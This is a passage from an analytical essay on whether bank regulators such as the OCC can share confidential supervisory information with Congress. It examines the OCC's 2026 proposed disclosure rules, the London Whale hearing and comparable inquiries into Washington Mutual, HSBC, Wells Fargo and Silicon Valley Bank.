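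Hagerty asked the regulators to let banks give confidential supervisory information to members of Congress whenever the banks choose. This would have helped a bank that believed the FDIC was overstepping its powers. But the bank would choose which documents to share, so a committee would still need the regulator's file.

### The OCC's proposed rules

In August 2026, the OCC (2026) proposed to rewrite its disclosure rules. It said the current rules put too much weight on confidentiality and too little on holding the agency accountable. They also make it hard for banks to share information for legitimate reasons, such as negotiating a merger.

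The proposal treats confidential supervisory information as a part of the wider category of non-public OCC information. A bank could share it without asking the OCC in six situations. The recipients would be:

- the bank's affiliates
- its service providers
- candidates for its most senior jobs
- potential merger partners
- those partners' American lawyers and consultants
- non-profit organisations, including trade associations, that combine data from several banks

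Most of these recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the OCC could enforce in court. The OCC would also remove the current rules' reference to criminal penalties for misusing its information, because it thinks the reference deters lawful disclosure.

The current rules do not address requests from Congress. The proposed rules would not apply to a request from a congressional committee or a sitting member, whether by subpoena or informal, unless it was made under the Freedom of Information Act. An OCC official could then no longer cite the disclosure rules as a reason to refuse. But the exclusion would neither require the OCC to hand anything over nor specify how it should decide whether to do so.

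The position of a bank that receives a congressional request is less clear. Congress is not among the six kinds of recipient, and the provisions for sharing with government agencies use a legal definition of "agency" that leaves out Congress. But the exclusion for congressional requests is not expressly limited to those addressed to the OCC, so a bank with a subpoena could argue that the exclusion applies to it too. A bank that wanted to volunteer a letter to a senator could not make that argument, because there would be no request. The OCC has therefore not clearly adopted Hagerty's idea of letting banks choose whether to disclose material to members of Congress, although it has adopted much of what he wanted for lawyers, consultants and merger partners.

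The proposal also addresses the worry that disclosure to one outsider will waive the privilege against everyone else, which might make an agency reluctant to cooperate. It provides that only the OCC can waive the bank examination privilege, and the OCC says that disclosing information does not waive it. Ginsburg's opinion partly supports the agency. It held that giving a bank its own report does not waive the privilege, because that is part of supervision. But giving the report to a committee is a different act, and a court might not treat the OCC's regulation as settling whether it waives the privilege.

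The comment period ended on 5 October 2026, and the OCC must consider the comments before issuing a final rule, so the current rules still apply.

### Whether disclosure makes people less frank

The OCC wants to relax its rules, but it still argues that supervision needs "a candid exchange of information". Ginsburg's opinion explains that examiners comment on a bank's affairs, the bank responds, and they usually settle matters without formal action. Examiners had to get most of their results by persuasion. In 1991 the OCC issued 83 cease and desist orders while supervising about 3,800 national banks, or roughly one order for every 46 banks.

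An examiner can demand a bank's records but cannot easily make its managers admit their doubts. A manager who expects to be quoted at a hearing may leave the talking to lawyers. An examiner with the same worry may soften a criticism, or make it by telephone and leave no written record. These reactions are plausible, and a committee would have trouble detecting them because the file would not show that anything had been left out.

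The evidence for the effect is thin. Ginsburg's opinion relies on earlier court decisions and on reasoning about how supervision works. The OCC's proposal asserts that inadequately controlled disclosure would chill criticism but does not measure how often this happens.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, examined Exemption 8, which covers bank examination reports, in *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act* (1995). ACUS wanted the exemption to continue for banks that were still open, partly because of the regulators' concern about candour. But it recommended publishing reports on failed banks, with delays and redactions where necessary, because the bank and examiner no longer had a relationship to protect.

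ACUS also urged the agencies to start by releasing reports on large failed banks as an experiment, partly to learn whether publication had any "significant untoward effects". This suggests that nobody had a good answer in 1995. A useful version of the experiment today would compare examiners' reports before and after a change in disclosure to see whether criticisms became vaguer or moved into unrecorded conversations.

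Comparisons with other industries help a little. ACUS pointed out that the act has only one other exemption for a single industry, which covers geological information about wells. Inspectors in other industries have to rely on general exemptions, such as those for trade secrets and open investigations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors also need plant staff to tell them about problems, yet the commission publishes its inspection reports on power plants, apart from sensitive security details. Inspections can evidently continue when the reports are public, but this does not show that nuclear inspectors write as bluntly as they would in secret. Banks also face a risk that power plants do not, because depositors can withdraw their money overnight.

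Congress has already narrowed the secrecy of bank examinations in one respect. Schotland (1995), a background study for ACUS, describes a House attempt to lift Exemption 8 broadly, which ended in a change to the Community Reinvestment Act under which regulators publish reports on how banks serve poorer neighbourhoods. In 1992 the Senate also gave broad support to a bill that would have removed the exemption for reports on failed banks. The community lending reports would be a good place to look for changes in examiners' frankness, although their subject is less likely to frighten depositors than a bank's losses.

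The London Whale case gives some reason to doubt that confidentiality makes banks candid with examiners. JPMorgan Chase kept the Synthetic Credit Portfolio out of the OCC's view even though the usual confidentiality was fully in force. One case cannot show how banks behave in general, and confidentiality may well make some of them franker. But a bank also has reasons to hide things from an examiner who can order it to sell assets or hold more capital, and confidentiality does not remove those reasons.

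No one has ever been able to promise complete secrecy. Ginsburg's privilege can give way in a lawsuit, and litigants often try to get examination files. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended*, an essay in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends the need for confidentiality but says it is difficult to preserve once a bank is fighting a private party in court. If any chance of disclosure were enough to silence bankers, they would already have stopped talking to examiners. The issue is how much a congressional inquiry adds to the risk. Inquiries after multibillion-dollar losses are rare, so their effect on ordinary examinations may be small. But few examiners have read the legal test for the privilege, and a televised hearing could make a stronger impression on them.

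It is also unclear whether the prospect of disclosure would make examiners write too little or too much. They might write less to avoid embarrassing a bank in public, as the usual argument about lost candour assumes, or they might bury serious criticisms among trivial ones because they expect senators to ask why nobody raised the alarm. Either response would make supervision worse.

The proposal to let banks share supervisory material with merger partners suggests that the OCC thinks candour can survive limited disclosure. The agency could fairly reply that a merger partner signs an agreement enforceable in court, whereas no court is likely to punish a senator for breaking a promise of confidentiality. I think the candour argument therefore supports careful limits on what a committee publishes, and perhaps on who may read the rawest emails, but it does not support keeping the files from a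 committee examining the regulator's own performance.

### The risk of a run

A bank can fail because its depositors believe it will. If they read that examiners doubt its management or its valuations, those with balances above the insurance limit have good reason to withdraw their money before checking the details. The Department of Justice's (2022) guide to Exemption 8 quotes a court as saying that the exemption's main purpose is to prevent disclosures that might cause an "unwarranted run on banks".

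ACUS said that even without a run, a bank might have to pay more to borrow or lose access to credit, and that trouble can spread to other banks because they lend to each other. It added that examination reports may contain preliminary views that turn out to be wrong, so outsiders could react strongly to a problem that the bank was about to fix or did not have.

Courts take this concern seriously when a member of the public asks for documents. The Department of Justice notes that the D.C. Circuit has described Exemption 8 as giving "absolute protection" and has protected even the records of closed banks. Requests can take years. In January 2026, in *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), the federal district court in Washington was still dealing with a 2019 suit for an independent monitor's 2015 report on HSBC's anti-money-laundering controls.

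A regulator cannot use Exemption 8 to withhold records from a committee, and the fear of a bank run is not a separate legal ground for refusing. That fear can still be a good reason for caution, because a leak could set off a run within hours, long before a court or the Senate could react. If a committee asks for the examination file of a bank that is struggling to keep its depositors, the regulator could reasonably offer an oral briefing or let a few committee staff read the file at the regulator's offices.

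But the danger of a run comes from leaks and publication, not from committee staff reading a document in private, so the argument mainly concerns how staff handle the material and when the committee publishes it. ACUS took a similar approach to failed banks. It wanted reports on them released, but would have delayed any disclosure that could reasonably threaten the solvency of a bank still open.

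The argument was weak by the time of the London Whale hearing. The bank had begun disclosing its losses ten months earlier and was still solvent, so depositors already knew the worst of the financial news. The argument would have been much stronger in early May 2012, before the bank disclosed the losses, when nobody outside it could tell how large they would become.

The OCC's proposal would make the public wait much longer. When someone requests a record at least 25 years old, the agency would release it unless it had good cause not to. The OCC reasons that most of the people involved would have left by then and that the criticisms would have little bearing on the bank's current condition. Letters from 2012 would reach that age in 2037. Twenty-five years seems far too long if the concern is a run, since a bank's funding and investments can change completely within a few years. The OCC has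 asked whether a different age would be better, and whether it should publish some ratings or Matters Requiring Attention once they reach a certain age.

### Open enforcement cases

The OCC also treats its enforcement records as confidential supervisory information. Under its proposal, even a consent order would remain confidential until both the agency and the bank had signed it, and would then become public. If a committee published the evidence earlier, the bank could learn what the OCC knew and adjust its negotiating position, and witnesses could read each other's accounts before giving their own.

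A regulator can also object to political pressure on its decisions. In *Pillsbury Co. v. FTC* (1966), a federal appeals court set aside an FTC order against the food company Pillsbury because senators had questioned the agency's chairman too closely about the case while it was pending. The court thought this had compromised the company's right to a fair decision. A Comptroller could cite the ruling to argue that senators should not interrogate officials about the size of a planned fine, but it is a weaker reason to withhold existing documents about what examiners saw and did.

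An open case does not by itself take away Congress's power to investigate. In *Sinclair v. United States* (1929), the Supreme Court held that a witness could not refuse a Senate committee's questions simply because the same matter was before the courts. A committee may still choose to wait, particularly if publishing evidence could let someone escape punishment.

ACUS recommended delaying disclosure of examination reports on failed banks when it could reasonably interfere with an ongoing civil or criminal investigation. The same approach would work for a committee's report on an open bank. The agency could identify the passages that would interfere with the investigation and explain why, and the committee could read them but agree not to publish them until the case ended. Without some way to review the delay, an agency could keep an embarrassing file secret by leaving a case open.

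By the time of the London Whale hearing, the OCC could no longer object that publication would disrupt negotiations over its cease and desist order, because the order was already final. An agency investigating individual traders could still have asked the Subcommittee to hold back particular evidence.

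## What followed publication

The Subcommittee released its report on Thursday 14 March 2013, the day before the hearing. Investors had known about the losses for months, but they had not seen the bank's emails and recorded calls or the OCC's confidential findings. Harm caused by the losses or the emails is not a reason to keep examiners' writing confidential, so it has to be separated from harm caused by releasing the OCC's findings.

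### The bank's shares and funding

JPMorgan Chase's shares were down 3.2 per cent at $49.37 during trading on the day of the hearing, according to Mikolajczak's Reuters market report, *Wall Street dips, weighed by JPMorgan*. The Senate report was only part of the bad news, as the Federal Reserve had just told JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs to fix flaws in how they decide what to pay out to shareholders.

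The Federal Reserve's announcement also contained good news, so its effect is hard to subtract. The Federal Reserve did not object to the bank's plans, and JPMorgan Chase (2013) said it could buy back another $6 billion of its shares over the following year. The bank also intended to raise its quarterly dividend from 30 cents to 38 cents.

Even if the Senate report caused the whole fall, investors were probably reacting to its allegations, based largely on the bank's own records, that the bank had ignored risks, misled them and fought its regulators. The report also disclosed that the OCC had lowered the management part of the bank's CAMELS rating, but this is unlikely to have surprised anyone who had read the OCC's public order in January, which criticised the bank's oversight and risk management. Prices on Monday 18 March are even harder to interpret, because a plan to tax bank deposits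 in Cyprus had unsettled investors in bank shares around the world.

There was no run on the bank. The Federal Reserve would probably not have let the bank spend $6 billion on its own shares if it had expected depositors to leave. A lower rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance bill, but the FDIC already has access to the ratings, so publishing them did not change what the bank paid.

There is therefore no good evidence that publishing the rating or quoting the letters harmed JPMorgan Chase. But the bank was large, profitable and solvent, and the letters were months old. The same disclosures about a weak bank could have done much more damage.

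### Later penalties

In September 2013 the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank a total of about $920 million over the trades, including $300 million from the OCC. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, fined it another $100 million in October.

The Senate report may have contributed to the OCC's fine. American Banker reported after the hearing that OCC officials were considering further action because of new data in the report. Waterhouse, the Examiner-in-Charge, told the senators that the report contained "a lot of interesting information that we have to digest still".

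In one of Levin's examples, the bank told regulators at a meeting on 16 April 2012 that it had lost about $580 million. It had already reported an estimate of $719 million internally, and the losses had reached $1.25 billion by the day of the meeting. A spokeswoman for the bank said its senior executives had always given regulators information they believed to be accurate.

The higher figures came from the bank's side, so the Subcommittee could have published them without quoting any supervisory letters, and the OCC would have learned just as much. The OCC had also been investigating since May 2012 and might well have fined the bank anyway.

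### Changes at the OCC

The OCC had started to respond long before the hearing. In 2012 it described a two-part review that would first assess the bank's controls, managers and board, then look for lessons for this and other banks. Curry said the agency was holding the bank to "the highest risk management standards", in line with an existing policy of "heightened expectations" for large banks. By October the confidential internal report had criticised the OCC's failure to follow up breaches of risk limits. The Subcommittee had opened its investigation in July, so the prospect of a hearing may have made that report tougher, but publication came too late to affect it.

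The clearest new step came in autumn 2013, when Curry invited foreign bank regulators to review the OCC. They spent nine days interviewing its senior staff, another American agency, and managers and directors at two large banks. American Banker reported that they advised the OCC to pull its resident examiners out of the largest banks. Curry called their report thoughtful but said the OCC had not yet had time to analyse it thoroughly.

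The advice seems relevant to a case in which 65 resident examiners learned of the trades from newspapers. But Curry had been trying to improve communication within the agency since he took over, so he may have wanted an outside review anyway. In 2014 the OCC also turned its heightened expectations into formal, enforceable guidelines. This was a significant legal change, but the policy itself predated the hearing.

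Nobody seems to have measured whether bankers or examiners became less frank after March 2013. But a bank may cite leaks as a reason to withhold data. In 2011 JPMorgan Chase stopped sending the OCC daily profit and loss figures for its investment bank. Douglas Braunstein, its finance chief at the time, testified at the hearing that Dimon had ordered this because several regulators had lost control of information the bank had given them.

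The OCC took two days to notice that the reports had stopped, and eventually persuaded Braunstein to restore them. Waterhouse testified that Dimon reacted angrily and had also said the OCC did not need so much detail. This suggests confidentiality was only part of the bank's motive. The bank also complained that regulators were careless with data, and a congressional inquiry does not necessarily make them more careless.

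### Whether disclosure to Congress waives protection

Shareholders who sue a bank would like to know what its examiners thought. After March 2013, they could argue that the OCC had waived its right to keep its files secret, because it had shown them to the Senate and the Senate had quoted them in public.

Judge Harold Greene wrote for the D.C. Circuit in *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979) that showing a document to Congress does not waive the government's right to withhold it from the public. The Army was planning a dam in Kentucky, and its General Counsel wrote a memorandum on whether the state was legally obliged to repay its share of the cost. The Army sent a copy to Carl Perkins, the local congressman. Murphy, who worked for a group concerned about dams, requested the memorandum under the Freedom of Information Act. The Army refused, citing Exemption 5, which protects the government's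 internal advice.

Greene relied on the act's clause about Congress, which preserves legislators' access to information that the public cannot have. If showing a document to Congress made it public, that special access would mean little. Agencies would also share sensitive documents more cautiously, so Congress would know less.

The court applied this to individual members as well as committees, as long as they received the document for official purposes. That is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's 2017 view that the clause covers only requests from committee chairs. Under *Murphy*, an agency that chooses to share a document with an ordinary member does not give up its protection against everyone else.

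Perkins had not promised to keep the memorandum secret. He twice offered it to an environmental group that opposed the dam, but his staff could not find it. Greene said the Army might have lost its privilege if Perkins had actually disclosed the document outside Congress.

The closest precedent for what happens when a committee publishes confidential material is Judge David Tatel's opinion in *Rockwell International Corporation, Appellant v. U.S. Department of Justice, Appellee* (2001). Rockwell had run the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant near Denver, and in 1992 it pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. A House subcommittee suspected that prosecutors had been too lenient. The Justice Department let the subcommittee read privileged memoranda on the express condition that it would not make them public.

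The subcommittee then published a 144-page report, and the department accused it of breaking the agreement by quoting the memoranda extensively. The department later published its own defence of the prosecution but withheld many of the documents attached to it. Rockwell asked for these attachments, received 226 pages and sued for the other 386.

Rockwell lost. The D.C. Circuit thought the department had a stronger case than the Army had in *Murphy*, because the department had obtained a promise of confidentiality before sharing anything. The court did not hold the subcommittee's quotations against the department. An agency should therefore ask a committee for an express promise of confidentiality, even if no court would enforce it, because the promise helps show courts that the agency meant to keep the documents secret.

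The department had also quoted some of the attachments in its own defence. Rockwell argued that the department could not use the helpful parts and hide the rest. Tatel replied that the department had used them in a public dispute with Congress, not against an opponent in court. By that reasoning, an OCC official who quoted an examiner's email at a hearing would probably not oblige the agency to release the whole file.

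Neither decision settles whether the sentences a committee prints remain protected. Older guidance from the Department of Justice says it is an open question whether a release authorised by Congress would waive protection. The department's *Waiver & Discretionary Disclosure*, part of its current guide to the act, says the D.C. Circuit does not let the government withhold information that is "officially acknowledged" or in the "public domain". That might help someone requesting a quoted passage from the OCC, but the passage is already in the Senate report. The unquoted paragraphs would be more valuable, and *Rockwell* suggests that they remain protected.

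Documents that an agency writes specifically for Congress are more vulnerable to disclosure. Tatel distinguished an earlier case in which the Justice Department wrote to the House Ethics Committee about a member's conduct. Exemption 5 did not protect that letter because it was not part of the department's internal deliberations. An OCC letter explaining the London Whale trades to the Subcommittee might also fall outside Exemption 5, although Exemption 8 could still protect its information about the bank.

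Both cases concern requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Shareholders in a lawsuit would instead seek the documents through discovery, when the parties gather evidence from each other and from outsiders. In discovery, a judge can override the bank examination privilege even if nobody has waived it. Publication could make a judge more or less likely to do so, because once the Senate has quoted a letter, there is less reason to keep it secret, but the shareholders also have less need for the original.

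### The shareholder suits

JPMorgan Chase's shareholders brought a class action in the federal court in Manhattan, where D.C. Circuit rulings are not binding. Three months after the hearing, JPMorgan Chase asked the court to dismiss the shareholders' second amended complaint in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2013).

The shareholders' suit centred on what Dimon and Braunstein said in a call with investors in April 2012. SDNY Blog, which follows the court, quotes the bank's argument that their reassuring remarks were consistent with what they had been told. Judge George Daniels let the case continue and later certified the class. The bank then settled for $150 million in 2015, according to Kessler Topaz, a law firm for the shareholders. SDNY Blog also reports that Daniels dismissed a related suit under ERISA, the law on employee benefit plans.

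There seems to be no published ruling on whether the shareholders could obtain OCC documents in these suits. The question may never have reached the judge, because the bank's emails were better evidence of what two executives knew in April 2012 than supervisory letters the OCC wrote from August onwards. The settlement removed any need for a ruling, so the case does not show whether disclosure to the Senate had weakened the OCC's position.

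The same court did rule on the privilege in other cases that year, with mixed results. In *Wultz v. Bank of China*, a suit over a terrorist attack, it ordered the production of regulatory communications over the OCC's objection. The OCC asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision would erode the privilege and damage supervision, and that the agency had relied in good faith on its disclosure procedures. The court rejected these arguments in May 2013, answering that the OCC had never affirmatively asserted the privilege (Orrick, 2013). The OCC lost because of how it had handled the litigation, which had nothing to do with Congress.

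In October, Judge Denise Cote upheld the privilege for documents of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. This time JPMorgan Chase was on the side seeking a regulator's confidential papers. The Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. JP Morgan Chase & Co* (2013), gives her reasoning that it would be anomalous for the privilege to protect documents from public requests but not from discovery.

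The OCC asserted its privilege again after the Senate report, in a March 2015 brief in another securities class action (OCC, 2015).

### Who controls the copies

When a committee obtains a supervisory letter, it holds a copy that the regulator does not control. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so the public cannot use it to get the Subcommittee's copy. The Senate also maintains that nobody can use legal process to take evidence it holds without its permission. The U.S. Senate's *To authorize the production of records by the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations* (2020) invokes this principle. That resolution let the Subcommittee share its files on the art industry and sanctions after a request from the Department of Homeland Security.

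The Senate gave similar permission for the London Whale files in November 2013, after a federal law enforcement agency asked to see them. It did so without objection, according to the Congressional Record's *Authorizing Document Production* (2013). The resolution allowed the Subcommittee's chairman and senior minority member, acting jointly, to give the records to that agency and to other government bodies with a legitimate need. According to LegiList's summary, recipients could include regulators and people authorised by state or foreign governments.

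This permission came after the regulators had imposed their fines, so it cannot explain them. It also did not extend to private plaintiffs. But it allowed the Senate to share an OCC letter with a foreign regulator, and the resolution did not require the OCC to agree.

Congress has also claimed control over papers in an agency's own files. In April 2017 Jeb Hensarling, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, wrote to a dozen agencies about their exchanges with his committee. In his letter to the Treasury, quoted by PBS, he said the records "remain subject to congressional control even when in the physical possession of" the agency. An opinion article in The Hill points out that his claim covered documents the agency itself had "created or compiled".

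BuzzFeed News' *These Federal Agencies Agreed To Conceal Some Of Their Communications* reports that the OCC was one of three agencies that agreed to refuse public requests for such records. Hensarling argued that the communications often contained sensitive information. Swanson's *House Lawyer Says Nothing Abnormal About Confidentiality Requests* gives the House's side of the dispute. A committee has a fair reason to keep its questions private during an investigation, since the questions may reveal whom it suspects.

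Transparency and civil liberties groups objected in a joint letter. The ACLU's *Letter to Financial Services FOIA 5.9.17* (2017) sets out the Supreme Court's two-part test for an agency record. The agency must have created or obtained the document, and must control it when someone requests it. POGO's copy of the letter, *Civil Society Responds to House Attempt to Limit FOIA* (2017), cites *Paisley v. CIA* (1983) on documents that Congress generates. In that case, the D.C. Circuit asked whether Congress had given up control of the document and left the agency free to dispose of it as it wished.

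Under this test, Hensarling has a reasonable claim to letters that his committee wrote and clearly marked as its own, but a much weaker claim to what agencies wrote. In *United We Stand America v. IRS* (2004), which the groups also cited, the D.C. Circuit treated the tax agency's reply to a congressional committee as an agency record, except for any parts that would reveal what the committee had asked.

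A supervisory letter remains the OCC's own record even when a committee has a copy, and Exemption 8 keeps it from the public in any case. Hensarling's approach matters more for the correspondence about such documents, including the committee's demands, the agency's objections and any conditions they agreed on. His letters did not cover the Senate's inquiry, but if the Subcommittee made a similar claim, it could keep the public from seeing the papers most likely to show whether it subpoenaed the OCC in 2012.

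## Other congressional investigations that used examination material

Before its London Whale report, the Subcommittee had used examiners' files in public investigations of Washington Mutual, a mortgage lender that failed in 2008, and HSBC, whose American bank had weak controls against money laundering. In 2020 the majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee used such files in an investigation of Wells Fargo. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, their regulators published supervisory files themselves.

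| Bank | Who published | State of the bank | Both parties involved? | What officials had already published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual (2010) | The Subcommittee | Failed | Yes | Inspectors general released a review at about the same time |
| HSBC (2012) | The Subcommittee | Open | Yes | A consent order |
| JPMorgan Chase (2013) | The Subcommittee | Open | Yes | A consent order |
| Wells Fargo (2020) | House majority staff | Open | No, each party's staff wrote its own report | Consent orders and the OCC's review of its own mistakes |
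| Silicon Valley Bank and Signature (2023) | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC | Failed | Not applicable | These were the first official releases |

In every case someone was investigating the regulator as well as the bank. The cases therefore provide little evidence of what would happen if a committee wanted examination files only to investigate a bank. The regulator would then have a better argument for refusing.

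### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual had about $300 billion in assets and was the sixth largest American depository institution. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was its main regulator, and the FDIC insured its deposits. In its announcement *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed feeble oversight, weak standards and infighting between the agencies for letting the bank make reckless loans.

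Levin and Tom Coburn, then the senior Republican on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, ran the inquiry together. According to their final report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, staff conducted more than two dozen interviews with people from the bank and the two agencies, including the heads of both agencies and the senior examiners assigned to the bank. It is unclear whether either agency received a subpoena.

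The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations released 92 exhibits at its hearing on 16 April 2010. The exhibit list for its *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010) includes a chart of the OTS's comments on the bank, so the public could read some of the regulator's views.

In its final report, the Subcommittee cited the OTS's 2004 examination report as a sealed exhibit, even though the bank had failed and no longer had depositors who might panic. But it released a January 2005 presentation to the bank's board listing criticisms from that examination that managers still had to address. In one, the examiners told managers to develop a strategy for subprime and other high-risk lending and present it to the board. Anyone sealing an examination report therefore also has to check the bank's own papers, because managers often copy examiners' criticisms into them.

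The Subcommittee also published letters between the two regulators. In 2006 the OTS refused to let the FDIC look directly at the bank's loan files, which the FDIC wanted to use to set the bank's insurance fees and judge the threat to the insurance fund. A senior FDIC official commented that the OTS "must really be afraid of what we might come across". Both agencies were entitled to see confidential material, so the need to keep it from the public does not explain the refusal.

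The quarrel probably made disclosure easier. The FDIC's statement to the hearing, *Examining the Role of Regulators in the Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), said the agency shared the Subcommittee's concerns. The FDIC had less to lose than the OTS, which received most of the criticism. In the London Whale inquiry, the OCC was the main regulator whose conduct was in question, and no rival agency had a comparable reason to volunteer its documents.

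Much of the criticism would have become public without the Subcommittee. The inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC had jointly evaluated Washington Mutual's failure, as the Treasury's inspector general told the hearing (Thorson (2010), in *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*). The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* reports that the Senate findings echoed theirs. The Subcommittee mainly added the emails and letters in which officials argued with each other.

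Congress abolished the OTS three months after the hearing. Levin had been using Washington Mutual as evidence for the most contentious parts of the reform bill, according to American Banker. But in June 2009 the Treasury had already proposed abolishing the OTS, so the hearing may have strengthened the case without changing the outcome.

### HSBC

HSBC was open and solvent when the Subcommittee published its 335-page report on 16 July 2012. Fox Business' *Regulator Let HSBC Woes 'Fester'* summarises the criticism of the OCC. The OCC's examiners had identified problems with the bank's money-laundering controls over six years, but the agency took strong action only after learning that two law-enforcement agencies were investigating.

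The most important confidential document was a 2010 supervisory letter, which found that HSBC's American bank had failed to monitor $60 trillion a year in wire transfers, some of which passed through Mexico and other high-risk places. *Senate Report Outlines Broad Lapses by HSBC Affiliates, OCC Officials*, a trade press article by Orsak, Monroe and Adams, predicted that the Subcommittee would unseal the letter at the hearing the next day. But the September 2012 version of the Senate report still marks it as a sealed exhibit. The public therefore learned the letter's main findings but did not see the letter itself, much as happened with the OCC's letters to JPMorgan Chase eight months after the hearing.

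These findings were embarrassing, but they gave depositors little reason to doubt that HSBC could repay them. The OCC had also issued a public order against the bank in October 2010, so the bank's poor controls were already public knowledge. Publishing this kind of criticism of an operating bank is safer than publishing an examiner's doubts about its solvency.

An HSBC executive announced his resignation during the hearing, and Curry, who had been Comptroller for about three months, apologised for his agency, according to FedFin, a financial policy consultancy. In September the OCC told examiners to count serious money-laundering failings against the management part of a bank's CAMELS rating, as the Subcommittee had recommended. This change is better evidence of influence than anything that followed the London Whale hearing, because it was specific and came within months of the recommendation.

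In December HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to settle American investigations. The OCC also issued a new consent order, which found that the bank had broken banking laws over several years and that its compliance programme had recently shown further weaknesses. Publishing examination findings during a criminal investigation did not prevent a settlement. It may have changed the terms the two sides were willing to accept, but the result does not show whether it did.

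The HSBC and London Whale inquiries were hardly independent. The Subcommittee opened the London Whale investigation in the same month as the HSBC hearing, under the same chairman, and dealt with the same regulator. Curry had just seen how the Subcommittee handled confidential letters, and he was already facing criticism over JPMorgan Chase's losses. A regulator with less experience of the Subcommittee, or less need to repair its reputation, might have resisted more.

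### Wells Fargo

In 2016 regulators fined Wells Fargo because its employees had opened accounts for customers without their consent. By April 2018 the bank and its parent company were under five consent orders from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In February 2019 Maxine Waters, the Democrat who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, opened an investigation into why the problems persisted.

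She and Al Green, who chaired the oversight subcommittee, requested documents by letter from Wells Fargo and the three regulators in April and from the bank's directors in May. Together, the recipients produced about 330,000 pages, and officials from all three agencies gave interviews. A request letter was therefore enough to get supervisory files from the OCC and the Federal Reserve, even though their heads were Republican appointees and the committee's chair was a Democrat.

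The House Financial Services Committee's *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020) quotes examination material. In a June 2015 supervisory letter, for example, the OCC called the bank's management of risks from its sales practices "weak" and said it "needs to improve". The OCC took no public action on those practices for more than a year afterward. The report also describes a confidential November 2013 agreement between Wells Fargo and the Federal Reserve that required the company to fix problems in nine areas and gave its directors 60 days to submit a plan for managing risk. The Federal Reserve rejected the first version of the plan in March 2014 because parts of it had "fundamental weaknesses".

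Staff did not reproduce these letters in the report. In footnotes, they gave each letter's date and page numbers and noted that it was "on file" with the committee. Much as with the Subcommittee's sealed exhibits, readers can see which letter a sentence came from but cannot check whether the rest of the letter was more favorable to the bank or the regulator.

The evidence against the OCC was easier to check because the agency had published some of it in an April 2017 review of its own work. The review concluded that the OCC "did not take timely and effective supervisory actions". In 2010 the agency had discussed about 700 employee complaints, many about staff gaming their sales targets, with the bank's managers but had not required an investigation. The House staff relied heavily on this review, which reduced their need to quote the OCC's confidential files. Their criticism of the Federal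 Reserve depended much more on confidential letters.

The committee never adopted the report. Republican staff wrote a separate one, the House Financial Services Committee's *Republican Staff Report*, which also drew on what regulators had told the committee. The Republican staff agreed with the Democrats that Wells Fargo had failed badly, and concluded that the bank was no closer to complying with the orders when its chief executive, Tim Sloan, resigned in March 2019 than when he took over in 2016.

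The parties differed more over the regulators. Republican staff issued the House Financial Services Committee's *Did the CFPB Let Wells Fargo “Beat the Rap”?* (2017) when their party controlled the committee and a Democratic appointee directed the CFPB. The Democrats' 2020 report accused political appointees who came to the CFPB under the Trump administration of "backchannel communications" with the bank. Either criticism may be right, but when one party's staff choose which confidential letters to quote, readers have reason to wonder what the other party's staff would have chosen. This was less of a concern with Levin's investigation because he worked jointly with Coburn and later with McCain.

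Of the congressional releases, this one came closest to interfering with ongoing supervision. The five consent orders were still open in March 2020, and the report covers the regulators' reactions in 2019 to plans the bank was still trying to get right. According to a committee release reposted by beSpacific, Waters said after the report came out that the OCC knew of dozens of cases at the bank in which more than 50,000 customers or accounts needed compensation or the harm exceeded $10 million. Managers who expect such details to reach Congress may be slower to report the next case.

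The report gives some reason to doubt that secrecy had made Wells Fargo candid with its regulators. House staff found that, until 2017, the bank's policy let it misuse attorney-client privilege to hide documents from them.

The House Financial Services Committee's *Holding Wells Fargo Accountable* (2020), a memorandum for the hearing on 11 March, lists as witnesses Elizabeth Duke, who chaired the parent company's board, and James Quigley, who chaired the bank's. Both resigned a few days before they testified. Comptroller Joseph Otting replied politely in public. The OCC said it appreciated the committee's oversight responsibilities, and regreport.info's *House Financial Services report faults regulators, Wells Fargo for poor response* (2020) quotes Otting defending his staff and welcoming the bank's new chief executive.

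There was no run on Wells Fargo, but any financial harm from the report is almost impossible to measure. The bank had agreed to a $3 billion settlement only weeks earlier, as Banking Dive points out, and the pandemic was driving down share prices everywhere in the week of the hearings.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Signature Bank, in New York, failed two days later. Details of Silicon Valley Bank's supervision soon leaked. The New York Times reported them first, and Good Morning America (2023) said ABC News had confirmed them.

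Later in March, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told the Senate Banking Committee that he would publish confidential supervisory information. regreport.info's *Fed set to release Silicon Valley Bank review findings Friday* (2023) quotes his reason: "the bank went into resolution, and its disorderly failure posed systemic risk". In resolution, the FDIC takes over a failed bank and sells or closes it.

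The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review on 28 April with more than two dozen confidential documents, including supervisory letters, examination results and warnings. It said the "substantial public interest" outweighed the need for confidentiality. Outsiders could read whole letters, such as one from November 2019 on the bank's governance and risk management, instead of relying on a committee's quotations. The FDIC also released supervisory material with its review of Signature, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

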